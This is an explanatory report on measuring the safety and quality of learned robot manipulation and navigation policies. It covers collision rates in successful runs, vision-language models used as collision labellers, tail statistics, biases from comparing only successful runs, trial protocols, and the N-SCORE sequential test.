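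Of these rules, the Chinese standards come closest to testing a policy's behaviour. A grasping success rate depends on the policy as well as the hardware, and one of the six standards sets out a simulation platform for testing different companies' robots in the same scenes under the same rules. But the requirements reported by Beijing Daily mostly cover success, speed and response time. They don't include a maximum number of collisions, a minimum clearance or a limit on contact force.

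## Collisions by policies that complete their tasks

In 2026, several research groups measured how often learned policies hit things. They ran published policies on established simulated benchmarks and recorded contacts as well as successes. Safety standards limit what a robot may do to a person but don't provide this data.

### Safe success on simulated tables and in kitchens

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 vision-language-action models, which are large learned policies that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output robot actions. Eighteen ran on LIBERO, a set of 40 tabletop tasks, and nine ran on 18 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa-365. The study kept each benchmark's tasks and success criteria, and scored 22,500 recorded runs afterwards.

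A run is safe if it breaks none of the rules that apply to its task. There are eight rules, three of which limit force:

| What the rule limits | Limit |
|---|---|
| Contact force: between any two objects, between arm and furniture, and between held object and furniture | 200 N |
| Movement of an object that is not part of the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of a held object while the robot carries it | 15° |
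| Downward slip of an object in the gripper | 2 cm |
| Torque in any joint | 87 N·m |
| Contact between parts of the arm | none |

All of the rules are "always" formulas in signal temporal logic, so breaking one at any moment makes a run unsafe. Each rule applies only to tasks where it makes sense, so the tilt rule doesn't cover putting a wine bottle in a rack, which requires tilting it, or carrying an empty bowl.

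| Policy | Benchmark | Successful runs | Safe runs | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | LIBERO | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | LIBERO | 94.2% | 72.0% | 25% |
| OpenVLA-7B | LIBERO | 69.4% | 77.4% | 16% |
| π0 | RoboCasa-365 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 38% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | RoboCasa-365 | 47.2% | 40.7% | 56% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa-365 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 46% |

On LIBERO, each of the fifteen policies with success rates above 90 per cent broke a rule in 18 to 28 per cent of its runs. In the kitchens, 38 to 56 per cent of each policy's successful runs were unsafe. Across most of the data, policies broke a rule in 58 per cent of failed runs and 22 per cent of successful ones.

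In the kitchens, policies with higher success rates were not safer. Five policies tested on the same starting conditions succeeded in 43 to 82 per cent of runs, but the share of safe runs was close to half for each.

Runs that peak at 201 and 500 newtons both exceed the 200-newton limit and count as unsafe, so Fan and colleagues also score severity. They divide the excess over the limit by a fixed amount and cap the result at 1. For force the fixed amount is also 200 newtons, so a 300-newton contact scores 0.5 and anything from 400 newtons up scores 1. In the kitchens, the policy π0 had the smallest share of runs that were unsafe successes, partly because it seldom succeeded, but it had the worst average severity.

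### How much depends on the limits

The 200-newton limit is loosely based on ISO/TS 15066, which protects people, but there are no people in these scenes. A cupboard door might survive 200 newtons, and a wine glass would not. Fan and colleagues describe the limits as stand-ins that others can recalibrate, and they rescored the same runs with different ones:

| Limits | Unsafe share of successes, LIBERO | Unsafe share of successes, RoboCasa-365 |
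|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Force 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Movement of other objects 50 mm | 13.1% | 45.7% |
| Tilt 30° | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| Force 500 N, movement 50 mm, tilt 30°, torque 176 N·m | 2.4% | 19.0% |

The LIBERO figure can therefore be anything from 2 to 37 per cent, depending on the thresholds the researchers choose. The ranking of the policies changes less, and the researchers conclude that it holds under moderate changes to the thresholds. This is true of the overall order, but less so of first place. When they raised the force limit to 500 newtons, a different policy ranked first for safety in all five groups of tasks.

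The simulated forces are also uncertain. MuJoCo, the physics engine behind both benchmarks, calculates contact once per simulation step. Fan and colleagues say that this smooths out brief, hard impacts and that the size of the force depends partly on the engine. On LIBERO, the typical force violation lasted a single control step of 50 milliseconds. When the researchers counted only violations lasting at least two steps, the number of force violations fell by 64 per cent on LIBERO and 30 per cent in the kitchens.

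That filter removes artefacts but probably also real impacts, since a robot arm's collision with a free hand lasts only about 8 milliseconds by the ISO formula. Even with the filter, 26 to 46 per cent of successful kitchen runs were unsafe, so single-step spikes don't explain most of the gap.

The displacement results are easier to trust because they depend on positions instead of forces. Once the robot had pushed an object more than 5 millimetres, the object typically stayed out of place for at least two seconds. Displacement accounts for most of the unsafe successes in one LIBERO group, where the robot puts a bowl on a plate. In the kitchens, most violations involve force or tilt.

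People watching videos flag far fewer runs as unsafe. In *SafeCasa*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) recorded 600 runs of GR00T N1.5 on six RoboCasa-365 pick-and-place tasks, and two annotators each labelled half of the tasks. They excluded 80 runs with unclear or multiple problems. Of the remaining 399 successes, 41 (about 10 per cent) were unsafe, whereas Fan and colleagues reported 56 per cent for the same model. Even if all 80 excluded runs had been unsafe successes, the share would have risen only to about 25 per cent.

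The two studies used different sets of tasks, which may explain some of the difference. A viewer also can't see force, so a hard push against a worktop may look harmless. But the annotators noticed things the rules would miss. Of the 83 unsafe runs they found, including runs that failed the task, 39 involved a dropped or slipping object, and SafeVLA-Bench can't apply its slip rule in RoboCasa-365.

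Other benchmarks define harm differently. *OopsieVerse* (2026) simulates damage to objects and also found that GR00T often caused damage on tasks where its success rate was high. Damage is closer to what a householder cares about, although Fan and colleagues point out that someone has to set each object's damage parameters by hand. *SafeStage* (2026) covers hazards before, during and after the manipulation, on the grounds that generic collision counts can't reliably detect when a policy completes its task unsafely.

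### Tasks that no policy completes cleanly

Some violations may come from the task instead of the policy. For each of 58 tasks, Fan and colleagues found the policy with the lowest share of unsafe successes. On 26 tasks, even that policy had some. On four, more than half of its successes were unsafe:

| Task | Lowest unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|
| Move an object from a drawer to the counter | 100% |
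| Turn a knob (LIBERO) | 89.5% |
| Move an object from the counter to a cabinet | 76.7% |
| Press the start button of a microwave | 57.1% |

Every policy broke a rule in every successful run of the drawer task. The researchers argue that if all policies complete a task only through forbidden contact, the task specification may need fixing. The success criterion might check only where the object ends up, so nothing discourages the robot from banging the drawer on the way. Or the task might need a firm push, in which case the force rule is too strict. Retraining one policy would be a poor way to fix either problem.

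This argument is plausible, but the data don't settle it, and Fan and colleagues say that a high minimum doesn't prove the violations are unavoidable. Policies trained on the same demonstrations could also have learned the same rough behaviour. A careful person steering the robot through the drawer task would be a simple test. If the person can stay within the limits, the fault lies in the policies or their training data rather than the task.

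### Making a successful policy more careful

Fan and colleagues also used their safety labels for training. They chose π0.5, which already succeeded in 99.5 per cent of test runs on the bowl-and-plate tasks but was safe in only 85.0 per cent. They ran it eight times from each of 200 starting arrangements. Of the 1,577 successes, 202 were unsafe, almost always because the robot pushed another object more than 5 millimetres.

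They then paired safe and unsafe successes from the same starting arrangement, which gave 607 pairs. A success label can't separate the two runs in a pair, because both completed the task. Training used a form of direct preference optimisation, which shifts a model towards the preferred example in each pair. For each pair it minimises

log(1 + exp(β[(L_safe − L⁰_safe) − (L_unsafe − L⁰_unsafe)])) + λL_safe

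where L is the policy's error in reproducing a run's actions, and L⁰ is the original policy's error on the same run. The first term falls when the policy gets better at reproducing the safe run relative to the unsafe one. The second keeps the policy close to the safe run's actions. The constants β and λ set the strength of each term.

| Training | Success | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 99.5% | 85.0% |
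| Imitating random successes | 99.0% | 84.0% |
| Imitating random safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Safe–unsafe pairs, average of three training runs | 98.7% | 90.8% |

Imitating only safe runs hardly helped, perhaps because those runs contained no examples of what to avoid. The paired method cut unsafe successes from 14.5 to 8.2 per cent of all runs. The share of safe runs varied between training runs, at 88.5, 89.5 and 94.5 per cent. The lowest share amounts to only seven more safe runs out of 200 than the original policy achieved.

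Most of the improvement came from two tasks where the bowl starts on top of a ramekin or beside a box of cookies. The original policy had 24 unsafe successes on these tasks, and the retrained versions had 9, 12 and 16. The test used new starting arrangements, but the tasks and scoring rules were the same as in training. Nearly all the labels concerned objects nudged out of place, so the study doesn't show whether the method would reduce hard impacts.

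### Robots that follow written directions

Mobile robots can also complete their tasks while colliding with things. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) introduced VLN-SAFE, which measures collisions by simulated robots following instructions such as "go downstairs, turn left, and stop by the kitchen table". A run succeeds if the robot stops within three metres of its goal. The simulator records a collision whenever a wall or piece of furniture cuts a forward step short.

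Six published policies each attempted 1,839 routes. Depending on the policy, between 38.5 and 56.8 per cent of successful runs included a collision. The share was highest for OmniNav, which also had the highest success rate. The first collision typically came about a third to a half of the way through the run.

These figures come from the usual simulator setting, which lets a robot slide along whatever it hits. Pham and colleagues repeated the runs with sliding switched off, so that a blocked robot stayed where it was:

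| Policy | Success, sliding | Success, blocked | Successes with contact, sliding | Successes with contact, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% | 17.6% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% | 20.9% |

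Every policy's success rate fell, and OmniNav's fell by more than half. Only three of the papers the researchers surveyed report their setting, so published success rates may not be comparable.

The share of successes that involved contact also fell for most policies, because robots that touched something were more likely to get stuck and fail. An evaluator who reports only this share could miss an increase in collisions. When StreamVLN couldn't slide, its share of successes with contact fell, but the share of its steps that ended in a collision rose from 6.8 to 41.4 per cent.

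The measured collision rate also depends on how contact is detected. Some programs infer a collision when the robot fails to move. When sliding is enabled, a robot can keep moving during contact, so this test misses the collisions in about 78 to 88 per cent of the runs that have them. For ETP-R1, it would lower the measured share of successful runs with contact from 41.7 per cent to 6.4 per cent.

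Pham and colleagues then added a guard, without retraining the policy, that checks each forward step. It blocks a step if the depth cameras show that the step would end with less than 5 centimetres of clearance, or if an earlier step from the same position and heading failed to move the robot. After blocking a step, the guard looks for a clear direction, turns the robot, moves it forward one step and returns control to the policy.

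With sliding off, the guard removed 62 to 98 per cent of collision steps across five policies, and success rose by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. With sliding on, success stayed about the same, while the share of runs that succeeded without contact rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points. Safety did not cost success in either setting. Tests of the separate parts on ETP-R1, with sliding off, show where the gains came from:

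| Guard | Success | Success without contact | Collision steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 29.1% | 18.1 |
| Memory of blocked steps only | 57.6% | 29.1% | 4.4 |
| Depth check only | 52.9% | 39.2% | 13.2 |
| Both | 57.4% | 39.2% | 3.2 |
| Perfect knowledge of obstacles | 62.6% | 61.3% | 0.2 |

The memory stops the robot from repeatedly pushing at the same wall, so it can finish the route. But the robot has to hit the wall once before the memory can help, so only the depth check increases the number of runs without contact.

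For some policies, the guard increased the share of successes that included contact. With sliding off, StreamVLN's share rose from about 18 to 41 per cent, because the guard rescued many runs that would otherwise have failed, and those runs often already included a collision. The guard also raised StreamVLN's contact-free successes from 22.8 to 29.7 per cent of all runs.

VLN-SAFE records whether contact happened but not how hard it was, and the simulated homes contain no moving people. The researchers have not tested the guard on a physical robot.

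### Marking collisions from images

No simulator lists a real robot's contacts, so an evaluator might use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text, to mark collisions in camera footage. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) tested this with TouchSafeBench in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*. They simulated 2,940 episodes of a four-legged robot sharing a home with a person, and took short clips of three moments each.

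In one task, the model classifies the robot as safe, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In the other, it predicts whether either kind of contact will happen within about a second. Each task has 450 clips, 150 for each answer. Some of the safe clips are near misses, where the person is close by but no collision follows.

The main score is macro-F1. For one answer, such as "touching the person", precision is the share of the model's uses of that answer that are right, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. F1 combines them:

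F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a model can't do well by raising the alarm on every clip. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three answers. Random guessing would score about 33 per cent, and calling every clip safe would score about 17 per cent.

GPT-5.5 scored highest at detecting present contact, with 56.2 per cent, when given images from two outside cameras as well as the onboard ones. A human expert given the same images scored 74 per cent. GPT-5.5's F1 was 73 per cent for contact with the person, 53 per cent for safe clips and 43 per cent for contact with the surroundings. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at predicting contact, with 51.2 per cent.

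The models were too unreliable to replace simulator records or human reviewers. On average across the conditions tested, they recognised only about 21 per cent of contacts with the surroundings, so a policy that often bumps into furniture could appear collision-free. GPT-5.5 with all cameras wrongly predicted contact in 74 per cent of near misses, compared with 22 per cent for the expert. These errors may not cancel out when an evaluator compares two policies, because they depend on what each policy hits and whether a camera can see it.

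Better models won't solve all of this. With only the onboard cameras, the expert's F1 for contact with the surroundings was 34 per cent, because no camera showed the robot's whole body. It rose to 60 per cent with outside cameras, though the expert saw the two camera set-ups in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of the gain. The expert also judged from three moments, which is harder than judging from a full video.

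Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a robot moving among people. The recordings contained no collisions, so the model only had to tell safe distances from near-collisions. It was right 52 per cent of the time, close to chance.

Kim and colleagues trained models to identify unsafe runs, using labelled simulated runs. Before training, one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, classified every run as safe. Its accuracy on real policy rollouts in the simulator was still 67 per cent, because two-thirds of them were safe, but its F1 for unsafe runs was zero. Training raised the F1 to 57 per cent. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose frames from unsafe runs around the moment when the problem began, and nobody assessing new footage would know that moment in advance.

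### Measurements on real robots

Fan and colleagues tested a cheap SO-101 arm on putting packages in a box. It succeeded in 26 of 40 runs, but in four of those successes the package slipped or fell early and still landed in the box. One of the four also displaced another object. With so few runs, the true share of successes that are unsafe could be from about 6 to 34 per cent. The arm had no calibrated force sensing, and one of the researchers labelled the videos, so the trial confirms that unsafe successes happen on hardware but can't be used to check the simulated forces.

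Other studies from 2026 measure force on real robots, but mostly for contact that the task requires. In *Compliance for Free*, Guda, Colomé and Torras (2026) used joint torque sensors to estimate the force a robot applied while wiping a whiteboard. With their policy, the typical force rose from 6.4 to 9.1 newtons when the robot was told to wipe firmly (p = 0.023). *ReForce* (2026) counts a run as a success only if the robot completes the task and the force stays below a limit, which is 1 newton for grasping a paper cup and 3 newtons for using tongs. The paper set these limits through repeated trials, looking for forces that avoided visible deformation or unsafe contact.

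Accidental impacts are hard to record on real robots. *Wrench-ACT* (Hechtl, Blei et al., 2026) fitted a UR5e arm with a force sensor for tasks such as inserting a peg and clipping in a fuse, but it collected force readings 60 times a second, which is too slow to catch every brief impact. Applying the SafeVLA-Bench rules to a real robot would also require cameras or markers to track every nearby object, because no sensor on the robot can detect that it has nudged a salt shaker by 5 millimetres.

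## From one run to many: averages, tails and comparisons

The jerk or clearance of a single run depends partly on luck. The starting arrangement may have been easy, and many learned policies choose their actions partly at random, so a second run from the same start can turn out differently. A tester therefore wants to know the measure's whole distribution, meaning how often each value would occur over many runs on tasks drawn from the task distribution. The values measured in a set of rollouts are a sample from the measure's distribution.

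Repeating each starting layout helps separate the effect of the task from the effect of the policy's randomness. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) ran each of its five policies three times on each of 28 staged layouts. If the three runs on a layout give similar scores but the layouts differ, most of the spread comes from the tasks. However, three runs on one layout give less information about the range of tasks than single runs on three layouts.

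Results from a sample of runs apply only to the conditions in which the runs were made. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) tested a policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table. When they added other objects, the policy succeeded in 38 of 50 runs if none of those objects was red, and in 4 of 50 if one was.

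### Averages and bad runs

Suppose two policies each complete 20 runs, with these invented values for mean jerk in m/s³, sorted from smoothest to roughest:

| Policy | Mean jerk in each run |
|---|---|
| Steady | 4.0, 4.2, 4.3, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4, 5.5, 5.7, 5.8, 6.0 |
| Erratic | 3.2, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8, 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.4, 4.5, 4.7, 4.9, 12.0, 16.0 |

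The erratic policy is smoother in 18 runs and very rough in two. Whether it looks better depends on the summary:

| Summary | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Median | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Interquartile range (width of the middle half) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 90th percentile (18th value of 20) | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 95th percentile (19th value of 20) | 5.8 | 12.0 |
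| Average of the worst tenth | 5.9 | 14.0 |

The means are equal. The erratic policy looks better on both the median and the 90th percentile, because neither is affected by how bad the two worst runs were. The standard deviation shows that something is unusual, but it would be just as large if two runs had been unusually good. The average of the worst tenth of runs, known in finance as conditional value at risk, gives the clearest warning here. It also keeps rising as the bad runs get worse, whereas a percentile may not change.

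For clearance, the dangerous values are the small ones, so the evaluator should report a low percentile and the average of the lowest tenth.

When the data are skewed, a median with an interquartile range is a sensible way to describe typical runs, but readers also need a figure for the tail. *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies* (2026) summarises the time robots took to reach a goal with the median, the interquartile range and a figure for the slowest tenth, so that rare slow runs stay visible.

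Tail figures from small samples are very uncertain. With 20 runs, the average of the worst tenth rests on two of them. Vincent and colleagues deal with this by putting a bound on the whole distribution at once. A simple version of the bound, slightly looser than theirs, adds a margin of

ε = √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

to the observed share of runs beyond any given value, where n is the number of runs and 1 − α is the confidence level. For 20 runs and 95 per cent confidence, ε is about 0.27. None of the steady policy's runs exceeded 6.0 m/s³, but on this evidence as many as 27 per cent of its future runs could. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 600 runs.

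### Comparing only the successful runs

Researchers often compute smoothness or duration only for runs that succeeded. But if two policies fail on different tasks, their successful runs come from different tasks too, so the comparison is unfair.

Suppose there are ten easy starts and ten hard ones, where the robot has to reach around something and any policy moves more roughly. A stronger policy is smoother than a weaker one on both kinds of start:

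| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy starts: successes | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Easy starts: mean jerk (m/s³) | 5 | 4 |
| Hard starts: successes | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Hard starts: mean jerk (m/s³) | 10 | 9 |
| Mean jerk over all successful runs | 5.8 | 6.2 |

The weaker policy looks smoother overall because it fails on most of the hard starts, and its average excludes those failed runs. The stronger policy completes eight of the hard starts, so its average includes more of the difficult motion.

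Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, report a reversal of this kind in a simulated handover of a microphone. They used a model that estimates progress from video to score how directly each run advanced towards completion, from 0 to 100. Each policy had 50 runs:

| Policy | Runs completed | Efficiency, successful runs | Efficiency, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 44% | 94.9 | 66.0 |
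| π0 | 98% | 88.4 | 88.1 |
| RDT | 100% | 84.5 | 84.2 |

Diffusion Policy is the most efficient of the three on successful runs but the least efficient across all runs. Part of this reversal comes from the formula, which gives incomplete runs a low score. Ji and colleagues suggest that Diffusion Policy works well within a narrow range of situations and recovers poorly outside it. It may also have succeeded mainly on the easier starts. Comparing the policies only on starts that all three completed would help distinguish these explanations.

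The first remedy is to compare the policies only on starts where both succeed. In the invented example, if those are the ten easy starts and two of the hard ones, the weaker policy averages 5.8 and the stronger 4.8, which is the right order. The energy-bar comparison has the same weakness. Both policies succeeded at least once on only six of the ten arrangements, so comparing smoothness on those six would be fairer.

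Matching discards the starts that only one policy can handle, which may be the most interesting ones. The evaluator should therefore report failures separately, including their number, starting conditions, and jerk or clearance. Part of a failed run, such as the reach before first contact, can often still be compared between policies.

Some researchers instead combine success and quality in a single number. *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule* (2026) counts each failure as taking twice as long as the policy's average successful run. If s is the success rate and t the average successful time, the penalised time is (2 − s)t. A policy that succeeds in half its runs, with an average successful time of 10 seconds, scores 15 seconds. This beats a policy that always succeeds but takes 16 seconds on average. The penalty for failing is smaller for faster policies, and a policy that never succeeds gets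 no score. Counting each failure as a fixed number of seconds would avoid both problems, but someone would have to choose that number.

### A protocol for physical trials

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing down the success criteria before the trials. Three of them once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate with the cup above the table for a few seconds, then put the cup down and tip it over. Two judged the run a failure and one a success. A written criterion would have specified whether the cup had to stay upright. They suggest that the person who designed the behaviour should write the criteria and somebody else should apply them, because a second person is more likely to notice where the wording is unclear. The evaluator should also not be the person who gave the demonstrations, since demonstrators know how to set up a scene so that the robot does well.

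Their shirt-folding experiment shows why starting conditions matter. Two policies each folded a T-shirt with two robot arms, five times from each of five starting conditions. The success rates were 72 and 80 per cent, which correspond to these counts:

| Starting conditions | Kress-Gazit and colleagues' policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
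| All five | 18 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

Every failure occurred in two of the five conditions. If a tester had tried A only on conditions 1 and 2 and B only on conditions 3 and 4, A would have succeeded 100 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent. With the conditions swapped, B would have succeeded 100 per cent of the time and A 30 per cent.

Matched starts also help testers notice when something other than the policy has changed. After someone reorganised the laboratory, the team ran policy A eight more times, twice from each of conditions 0, 1, 3 and 4. The policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier runs from those conditions, but it failed all eight new ones. If the success rate had stayed the same, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about two times in a thousand. Four of the eight failures were on conditions where the policy had never failed before.

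The team suspected a shift in the surroundings but did not identify it. The image overlay they used to restore the shirt's position could not ensure that the lighting, background and camera were unchanged. If they had tested policy A before the move and B after it, they might have concluded that B was useless.

Interleaving the policies protects against this. The tester runs all of them in the same session, in mixed order, without knowing which one is running. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) ran every policy in random order from one start before moving to the next, so changes in light, wear or the operator's attention affected all policies about equally. *Mulligan* (2026), which cites the 0-of-8 result as its reason for interleaving, used 50 starting states held out from data collection and gave the policies anonymous labels. Interleaving makes the comparison fair, but absolute success rates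 can still change from one laboratory or day to the next.

Evaluators make mistakes in their records even with written criteria. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) rechecked about 27 per cent of its nearly 2,700 real-world runs and updated the records for five.

The last part of the protocol is a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about each run. For the two-armed pancake task, the rubric gave these results:

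| Question | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did both arms pick up their spatulas? | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Did the robot flip the pancake? | 18 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 23 of 23 |
| Did it pick up the pancake? | 15 of 18 | 12 of 17 | 5 of 23 |
| Did it complete the task? | 15 of 18 | 11 of 17 | 4 of 23 |

Policy C's success rate is 17 per cent, but it flipped the pancake every time. Nearly all of its failures came when it tried to lift the pancake afterwards, so a developer could concentrate on that step or let another policy take over after the flip.

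The protocol does not specify how many runs are enough. From the pancake results, Kress-Gazit and colleagues put the probability that policy B is better than A at 11 per cent, even though A led by 83 per cent to 65. With ten times as many runs and the same percentages, there would be almost no doubt that A was better. Readers therefore need the number of runs as well as the percentage, but many papers omit it. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 methods for robot hands with several fingers and found that the number of trials behind a reported rate was stated for only 70.

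### Stopping early with N-SCORE

Testers would like to stop as soon as one policy is clearly better, because each physical run takes time. With an ordinary statistical test, stopping on a good result raises the risk of a false positive (a reported improvement where there is none), because each check of the data is another chance to get one. For a standard test at the 5 per cent level, five evenly spaced checks raise the risk to about 14 per cent. Vincent and colleagues warn that their bounds also fail if a tester keeps running the robot until enough good results appear.

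Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose a test called N-SCORE that allows a look after every run. It compares an old policy with a new one as follows:

1. Choose the acceptable risk of a false positive, α, and a maximum number of runs. Set a running product X to 1.
2. Run each policy once and give each run a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores better.
3. Multiply X by 1 + ξ(r_new − r_old), where r_new and r_old are the two scores and ξ is a number from 0 to 1.
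4. If X has reached 1/α, stop and conclude that the new policy has the higher average score. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.
5. Otherwise, use all the scores so far to choose the next ξ, and return to step 2.

X rises when the new policy scores higher and falls when it scores lower. The number ξ controls how strongly X reacts. It starts at zero, so the first pair only helps to choose the next value. Here are five pairs with invented scores and invented values of ξ:

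| Pair | Old policy | New policy | Difference | ξ | Multiplier | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0.7 | 1.21 | 1.74 |

The evidence favours the new policy, but X is still far below the threshold of 20. If every later pair had a difference of 0.3 and ξ stayed at 0.8, X would cross the threshold after another 12 pairs. At this α, the test cannot finish before the sixth pair, because X can at most double with each pair after the first, and reaching 20 takes five doublings.

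A larger ξ makes X grow faster when differences are positive but shrink more when they are negative. With ξ = 1, a difference of +0.3 followed by −0.3 gives 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91, so X loses 9 per cent even though the differences sum to zero. N-SCORE sorts the past scores into bins and chooses the ξ that would make X grow fastest if future scores followed the same pattern. A poor choice slows the test but does not invalidate it.

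The guarantee against false positives holds because X does not grow on average when the new policy is no better. In that case, the average difference in scores is zero or negative, so the average multiplier is at most 1. This requires fixing ξ before the next scores are known.

Suppose that X nevertheless reaches 20 with probability p, and that the tester stops when it does. Since X can never be negative, its average final value is at least 20p. But that average cannot exceed the starting value of 1, so p is at most 1/20. This result, known as Ville's inequality, covers the whole sequence of runs, so the tester can check X after every pair, stop at any point, and continue later without raising the probability of reaching 20 above 1/20.

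The paper's theorem misstates this guarantee as a limit on the probability that a reported improvement is false. Its proof limits the probability of reporting an improvement when none exists. The difference matters because a team that tries a hundred ideas, only one of which works, could report about five false improvements alongside the real one.

If X never reaches the threshold, the test is inconclusive. That does not show the policies are equally good.

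### How many runs it saves

Snyder and colleagues tested N-SCORE on records of more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated runs. One comparison used ten two-armed tasks, five in simulation and five on real robots. It asked whether a policy that had first trained on many tasks outperformed one trained only on the task in question. The graded scores gave partial credit for completing parts of the task. STEP, an earlier sequential test, uses only success or failure:

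| Setting | Fixed number of runs | STEP | N-SCORE with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

The headline savings of up to 70 per cent over fixed-size testing and up to 50 per cent over success-or-failure tests come from the simulated tasks. On real robots, the savings were 43 and 24 per cent respectively. The savings also depend on the size of the original experiment, because a smaller experiment has fewer runs to cut.

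Most of the gain in this comparison came from stopping early and using partial-credit scores. Given the same scores, an older general-purpose method, WSR, needed 604 simulated runs and only 260 real ones. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage when policies performed similarly. In a comparison of four policies from RoboArena, a public benchmark in which many laboratories test policies on real robots, N-SCORE ranked all four after 1,419 runs. WSR used 1,881 runs and still could not determine which of two policies was better.

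### Using it for jerk and clearance

Snyder and colleagues present N-SCORE as suitable for smoothness, but their experiments used task progress and reinforcement-learning rewards. Applying it to jerk requires some care because the scores must lie between 0 and 1. Without that limit, a single bad run could make the multiplier negative and break the proof. Jerk has no natural maximum, so the tester has to choose a cap before seeing the data, for example

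r = 1 − min(jerk, J) / J

where J is the cap.

The cap J affects both how many pairs the test needs and what it measures. With J = 20 m/s³, a policy whose mean jerk is always 4 scores 0.05 higher than one whose mean jerk is always 5. Even with no noise and ξ at 1, the test would need 62 pairs after the first. With J = 10, the difference doubles to 0.10 and the test would need 32, but every value above 10 counts as 10.

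In the earlier example, that would hide most of the erratic policy's roughness. Its two worst runs, 12 and 16, would each count as 10, so its average would fall from 5.0 to 4.6, while the steady policy's would stay at 5.0. If future runs followed the same pattern, N-SCORE would eventually rate the erratic policy as smoother. With a cap of 20, both averages would be 5.0, so there would be no real difference for the test to detect. Neither result would reveal the rough runs, because N-SCORE compares means and not tails.

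A tester who cares about rough runs can instead score each run 1 if its jerk stays below a chosen limit and 0 if not. The mean score is then the share of acceptable runs. Suppose the limit is 10 m/s³, the erratic policy exceeds it in one run in ten, and the steady policy never does. With ξ at 1, X doubles each time the erratic policy exceeds the limit and otherwise stays the same. Five doublings would take about 50 pairs on average. This takes longer than comparing means that are far apart, but it compares how often each policy produces a rough run.

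Snyder and colleagues warn that running both policies from the same start can make their scores dependent. They suggest keeping the result of only one randomly chosen policy from each start, which would discard half the data in a two-policy comparison and lose the benefit of matching. This correction seems unnecessary for N-SCORE's guarantee, because the average difference between two scores is the same whether or not they are dependent.

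The proof requires each new pair to be a fresh draw from the task distribution. Ten fixed arrangements in a known order do not strictly meet this condition, nor does a session in which the lighting gradually changes. Choosing the next arrangement at random solves the first problem. Snyder and colleagues consider the effect of fixed groups of starts negligible when each group has many runs.

If the number of runs is fixed in advance, a simpler test works on matched data without any cap. *VoLo* (2026) computes the difference between two methods on each task and averages the differences. It then calculates how often an average as large would arise if the sign of each difference were random. If the methods were identical, their labels would be interchangeable on each task, so every combination of signs would be equally likely. The test could use jerk directly, but repeating it after every few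 runs would raise the risk of false positives.

### Testing many measures at once

The more measures an evaluator uses to compare two policies, the more likely a false positive becomes. With ten independent measures, each tested at the 5 per cent level, and policies that do not differ on any of them, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate.

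The Bonferroni correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α by dividing α by the number of tests. With ten measures and α = 0.05, each test must meet a limit of 0.005, and N-SCORE's threshold rises from 20 to 200. If X grows by a constant factor with each pair, reaching 200 takes about 77 per cent more pairs than reaching 20.

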